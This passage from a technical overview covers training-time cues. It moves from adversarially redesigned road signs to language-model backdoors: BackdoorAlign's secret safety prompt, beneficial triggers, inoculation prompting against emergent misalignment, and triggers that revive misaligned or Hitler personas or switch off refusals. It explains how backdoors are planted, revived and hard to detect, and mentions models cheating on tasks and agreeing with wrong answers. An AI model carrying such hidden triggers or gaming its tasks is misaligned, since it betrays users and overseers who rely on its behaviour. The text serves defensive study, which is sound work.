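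Both rows compare adversarially trained networks, so the gains are in addition to those from adversarial training. Choosing colours at random, or to be as different from one another as possible, worked less well than optimising them. Networks trained from scratch on the finished designs did about as well as the one trained during the redesign, so the signs, unlike the frames on CIFAR-10, don't depend on one set of weights. However, the stickers were digital, and nobody attached them to real signs.

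In an online study with 108 participants, people correctly identified 94% of the ordinary signs, 93% of those optimised against stickers and 90% of those optimised against small pixel changes. Only the 90% result differed significantly from the result for ordinary signs. Participants first saw a legend explaining the signs, so the study tested whether people could identify the new designs after being shown what they meant, not how a driver would react to an unfamiliar one.

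The pattern added to a redesigned sign could still end up on the wrong object. If someone covered most of a stop sign's background with the grid for a speed limit and left the word "stop" readable, a driver might respond to the word and a classifier to the grid. Yang tested patches covering up to 30% of the sign, which would not be enough to replace the whole background.

### When the cue disappears

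A cue present in both the training and test images can also make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted the images in CIFAR-10 by raising the values in one colour channel by a quarter of the full range. In one version, they tinted 95% of the images in half of the classes red and the other 5% green, and did the reverse for the remaining classes. They trained ResNet-18 networks without adversarial training and attacked them on tinted test images.

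The more strongly the tint correlated with the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large on attacked images as on clean ones. Making images lighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

The tint probably helps because, like Khan and Abusager's white square, it is too large a change for small perturbations to undo. It shifts a colour channel by about 64 out of 255, so an attacker limited to changes of, say, 8 can't turn a red tint green.

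The effect also appeared with natural backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues trained and tested some networks on objects placed in front of backgrounds from the same class, and others on objects placed in front of random backgrounds. Matching backgrounds raised accuracy on clean images, and in nearly all cases raised accuracy under attack even more.

The benefit lasts only while the cue stays in place. Moayeri and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks, which rely more on backgrounds, with ordinary ones on two further image collections. Both kinds of network kept about the same share of their normal accuracy on ImageNet pictures with corruptions such as noise and blur, which affect the object and the background alike. The adversarially trained networks lost a larger share on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings and from unusual angles. Corruption tests like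 those of Salman and colleagues also leave the cue in the picture, so they can't show what happens without it.

Removing an unadversarial patch takes away only what the patch had added, because the unaltered network never trained with it. The toy racing car goes back to 22%. A classifier trained on redesigned signs could lose much more when the new colours are missing, because every sign in its training set had them. When every image of Turner and colleagues' target class carried the trigger, their network misclassified all clean images of that class. Old signs will stay on the road for years after a change of standard and new ones will fade, so a classifier for the new signs would have to train on both.

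## Training-time cues in language models

A classifier trained on redesigned road signs depends on the new colours when it is in use. Designers of language models have planted some cues that must likewise stay in place after training, and others that they remove once training is over. These cues are text, usually an instruction or a marker in the system prompt, which an operator puts before the user's message.

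### A secret prompt for safe answers

Companies that offer language models often let customers fine-tune them on their own data. A customer who uploads harmful requests with helpful answers can undo the model's training to refuse such requests. BackdoorAlign, a defence that Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues published in 2024, ties safe answers to a secret prompt that only the provider knows:

1. The provider collects harmful requests and pairs them with safe answers.
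2. It puts the secret prompt in front of each request.
3. It trains the model on these examples as well as on the customer's data.
4. When the model is in use, the provider puts the secret prompt in front of every user's message.

A variant of the two-input model shows why this can work. Let the score for refusing a harmful request be b + wt, where t is 1 if the secret prompt is present and 0 otherwise. At first b is 4, so the model refuses with a probability of 0.98. The customer's examples lower b to −4, which reduces the probability to 0.02, but w doesn't change because those examples don't contain the secret prompt. If the provider's examples have raised w to 8, the score with the prompt is −4 + 8 = 4, and the model again refuses with a probability of 0.98. In a real model, the two kinds of example share most of the weights, so the customer's data could somewhat weaken the link between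 the secret prompt and refusal. The model also has to learn to refuse only harmful requests, because the secret prompt comes before harmless ones too.

The protection lasts only while the provider controls the input. Anyone who ran the fine-tuned weights without the prompt would get the unsafe model. Leaking the prompt would be less dangerous than leaking a trapdoor trigger, since the prompt produces refusals. But a customer who knew the prompt could presumably put it in front of harmful training examples and train away its link to refusals.

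### Trigger, activation and utility

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, treat BackdoorAlign as a special case of a more general design. They describe a beneficial backdoor by three parts:

new model(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

T is the trigger, A is the activation mechanism that checks whether the input x contains T, U is the utility function (the behaviour the designer wants), and f is the original model. In the experiments, the model learns to recognise the trigger during fine-tuning instead of using a separate program for A, so it can miss the trigger.

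They tested four tasks, each with a marker in the system prompt that the model's owner controls and users don't see:

| Task | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses harmful requests | Behaves as usual |
| Access control | States that medical access is granted and gives a medical answer | Gives a disclaimer or refers the user elsewhere |
| Personalisation | Opens with a fixed friendly sentence | Answers in its normal style |
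| Model identity | Names the team that configured it | Calls itself an AI assistant |

For each task, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the planted behaviour appeared in every test with the trigger. Both exceptions were with Gemma 2, where the behaviour appeared in 94% of these tests for personalisation and 82% for access control. Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared in at most 4% of tests. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 needed only 10 to 20 examples with the trigger for it to work almost every time, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 took about two and a half minutes.

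The low refusal rate without the trigger may be a bad sign for safety. In the paper's example of untriggered behaviour, the model goes along with a request for an app to evade speed cameras. If the untriggered test requests were harmful too, a rate of 0% means the model refused none of them, and the fine-tuning would have made its existing safety depend on the trigger instead of adding to it.

Li and colleagues also report that general abilities hardly changed, but some of their tests could not have shown a loss. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, all 16 fine-tuned models scored 50%, about what guessing would give. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, Qwen2.5 scored between 72% and 86% depending on the planted behaviour.

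#### Further training and several triggers

The researchers fine-tuned the models again to see whether the behaviours would persist. The behaviours mostly survived training on general instructions, which resembles the original fine-tuning, but training on computer code weakened some of them. The safety behaviour was especially sensitive in certain models. When a behaviour weakened, the trigger usually worked less often rather than causing erratic answers. The researchers expect the triggers to last best if later training leaves the system prompt largely alone.

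These were routine updates, with no attempt to remove the behaviours and no training on harmful answers. The results therefore don't show whether the safety trigger would still work after a customer fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, which is the attack BackdoorAlign is meant to counter.

Li and colleagues also planted all four behaviours in the same model. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, each trigger still worked almost perfectly. In Gemma 2, access control, already the weakest of the four when planted alone, became much less reliable, while the other three still worked. The researchers suggest that the behaviours compete for the same internal features and that stronger ones, such as safety, can suppress weaker ones. They call for explicit rules about which trigger takes priority and for tools to check which triggers a model contains. An owner would need such tools to tell a declared safety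 trigger from an attacker's, because both come from the same kind of training.

### An instruction used only in training

In inoculation prompting, the designer takes training examples that show an unwanted trait and adds an instruction asking for that trait, then leaves the instruction out after training. Two groups developed the idea independently. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Inoculation Prompting* on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these examples learns both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every example, GPT-4.1 later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

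The researchers repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model, testing it with a system prompt that only asked for concise answers. After inoculation against Spanish, 75% of answers were in capitalised English, although no training answer had been in English. After inoculation against capitals, 96% were in ordinary Spanish. The 75% fell to 35% when the prompt didn't ask for concise answers, so inoculation does not always separate Spanish from capitals cleanly.

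The main application of these cues is reducing emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code may also give hostile answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this effect. Training on odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some misalignment, and the same instruction reduced it. Models trained on insecure code with the instruction still wrote insecure code. The instruction described general malice and not the coding fault, which may be why it suppressed only the malice.

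The method can also weaken an attacker's backdoor. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in each request and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data produced a model that was misaligned when the trigger was present. The trigger lost most of its effect when every training example carried an instruction describing an unusual behaviour that appears only when the request contains an unusual token. The defender must suspect a backdoor of this kind, but doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned. Instructions that mentioned only evil or only unusual behaviour were much less effective.

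#### A spurious correlation in restaurant reviews

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a model similar to the classifiers in earlier sections. They trained a Llama 3 model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned the ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 0, 1 or 2. In the test data the correlation was reversed, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

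The inoculation stated the spurious correlation, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. With the best wording, the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost because of the correlation. Similar statements about food or shoe size helped much less. The same paper reports less cheating on programming tasks, less agreement with users' wrong answers and less abusive language after inoculation against each behavior.

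### Why the trait may not become general

In the two-input model, an example changes the weights very little if the model already gives its label a high probability. An instruction that asks for the trait raises that probability before training starts, which leaves little to learn. Wichers and colleagues express this in a formula for how much training changes a trait when the instruction is absent:

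change = k (T* − T_s)

T* is how strongly the trained model shows the trait when given the instruction, assuming it has fully learned to match the training answers. T_s is how strongly the untrained model shows the trait when given the instruction. k is the share of the learned change that carries over when the instruction is absent.

Suppose the untrained model scores 10 out of 100 on three traits, and the training answers score 90 on each. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise all three to 90. The instruction asks for the first trait, has no effect on the second and also encourages the third:

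| Trait | Untrained, with the instruction | Trained, without the instruction, k = 1 | The same, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| Wanted, unrelated to the instruction | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Wanted, encouraged by the instruction | 60 | 40 | 25 |

The last row corresponds to a failure the researchers observed. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful as the inoculation. This kept the model from learning playfulness, but the model also failed to learn empathy, presumably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. When the answers were playful and brief, an instruction to be brief worked well, and the model kept nearly all of the playfulness. In these tests k was close to 1.

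Inoculation prompting follows similar logic to Shortcut Debiasing, with the instruction in place of the attached numbers that copied a person's gender. But the network had to learn to use those numbers, and on one task it hardly did, whereas an inoculation prompt relies on what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues found that "You are Alice" worked as an inoculation against German only after they had taught the model that a character called Alice speaks German.

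This suggests trying several instructions on the untrained model and keeping the one that brings out the trait most strongly. The correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and the benefit of the inoculation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests. Small changes in wording can still matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

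#### Results that the formula does not explain well

One of the programming experiments fits this account poorly. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, so T_s was no higher with the instruction than without it. Training with these instructions still reduced cheating. In the formula, this benefit can only come from a low k, meaning that the model learned to cheat, but mainly when asked to.

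The instruction would then be a trigger and the unwanted trait a backdoor. The instruction's meaning still mattered, since sentences unrelated to cheating worked much less well. The instruction may partly prevent the model from learning the trait and partly become a trigger for it, in proportions that depend on the model and the instruction. This difference matters because the trait can come back if the model has tied it to the instruction, but not if the model never learned it.

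### Bringing the trait back

Tan and colleagues had already found that general misalignment was fairly easy to elicit from inoculated models. Telling a model that it was evil brought the misalignment back, and "You write secure code" did so to some degree. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They inoculated GPT-4.1 models against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tried other system prompts. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers. That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code, so the behaviour came from the training and not from the prompt alone.

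In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format identified as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time, and in one the inoculation failed. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

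The persona could return without the exact instruction used in training. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but brought the persona back at a rate of 90% in others. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also revived it. But when the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back. So a designer can't safely infer one instruction's effect from another's.

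Dubiński and colleagues cite other work from 2026 that reaches similar conclusions. Maxime Riché and a co-author argue that inoculation makes behaviour depend on whether the prompt is present. Joseph Bejjani fine-tuned a small Llama model on risky financial advice and found that the instructions that gave the best protection were also the strongest triggers when reused at test time. Wichers and colleagues had found less consistent results. Inoculation made two of their six models more likely to follow instructions asking for the unwanted behaviour, and had little effect or the opposite effect in the rest.

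#### Training on the model's own answers

Dubiński and colleagues also looked for ways to weaken the link. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. The exact instruction later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% when they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In the second case, similar or opposite instructions had no effect. In terms of the formula, the model's own answers are already close to what it gives under the instruction, so there is less to learn. The improvement did not appear in every model they tried.

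Including written reasoning in the training answers also seemed to help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the exact instruction fell from 18.4% in the original experiment to 3.1% with reasoning. It fell to 6.3% when the researchers generated the answers with reasoning but deleted the reasoning before training, so most of the drop did not require training on the reasoning itself.

These details matter because the method is already in commercial use. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers according to the rewards they receive. Anthropic also reported that it had begun using the method for its Claude models. The models in that study wrote out their reasoning, and the unwanted trait was cheating on tasks, which is arguably milder than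 a Nazi persona. These differences may explain the better result. But the evaluations left the instruction out, so the figure doesn't show how the models would respond to that instruction or a similar one.

#### Costs for wanted behaviour

A low k can also weaken wanted traits. In the table above, it reduces the unrelated wanted trait from 90 to 50, because the model learns part of that trait only for inputs with the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues did not test for this, and the values of k that Wichers and colleagues measured suggest that the loss is often small. However, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it worse at learning to write in capitals, and training a model on abuse-free data with added instructions asking for abuse made it worse at following instructions generally.

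The designer also has to know the unwanted trait well enough to describe it. Methods that need labels for a bias attribute have the same limitation, although writing one sentence takes much less work than labelling thousands of images.

### How this differs from a classifier

A backdoor in an image classifier usually leads to one class, whereas a backdoor in a language model can lead to any text. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) distinguishes backdoors that force a fixed response from those that switch off a model's refusals. The second kind produces a different answer to every harmful request, so a defender can't look for one suspicious output. The trigger can also be an ordinary phrase, such as the paper's example "Current year: 2026", which would look natural in many system prompts.

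Misaligned text is harder to count than stickered stop signs that a classifier labels as speed limits, because each answer has to be judged. Tan and colleagues had another language model score answers to eight questions on a scale from 0 to 100. After removing answers that made little sense, they counted those scoring below 50 as misaligned. A different judge, threshold or set of questions would give a different misalignment rate.

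An average over questions can hide failures on particular questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. With a system prompt that asked for answers as code, the average rate of misaligned answers was only 0.41%, but these answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. Testing only the exact trigger can also miss failures, because related phrases may work too, and nobody can test them all.

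Such triggers can arise without anyone choosing them. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the trip was a road trip. Someone who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.
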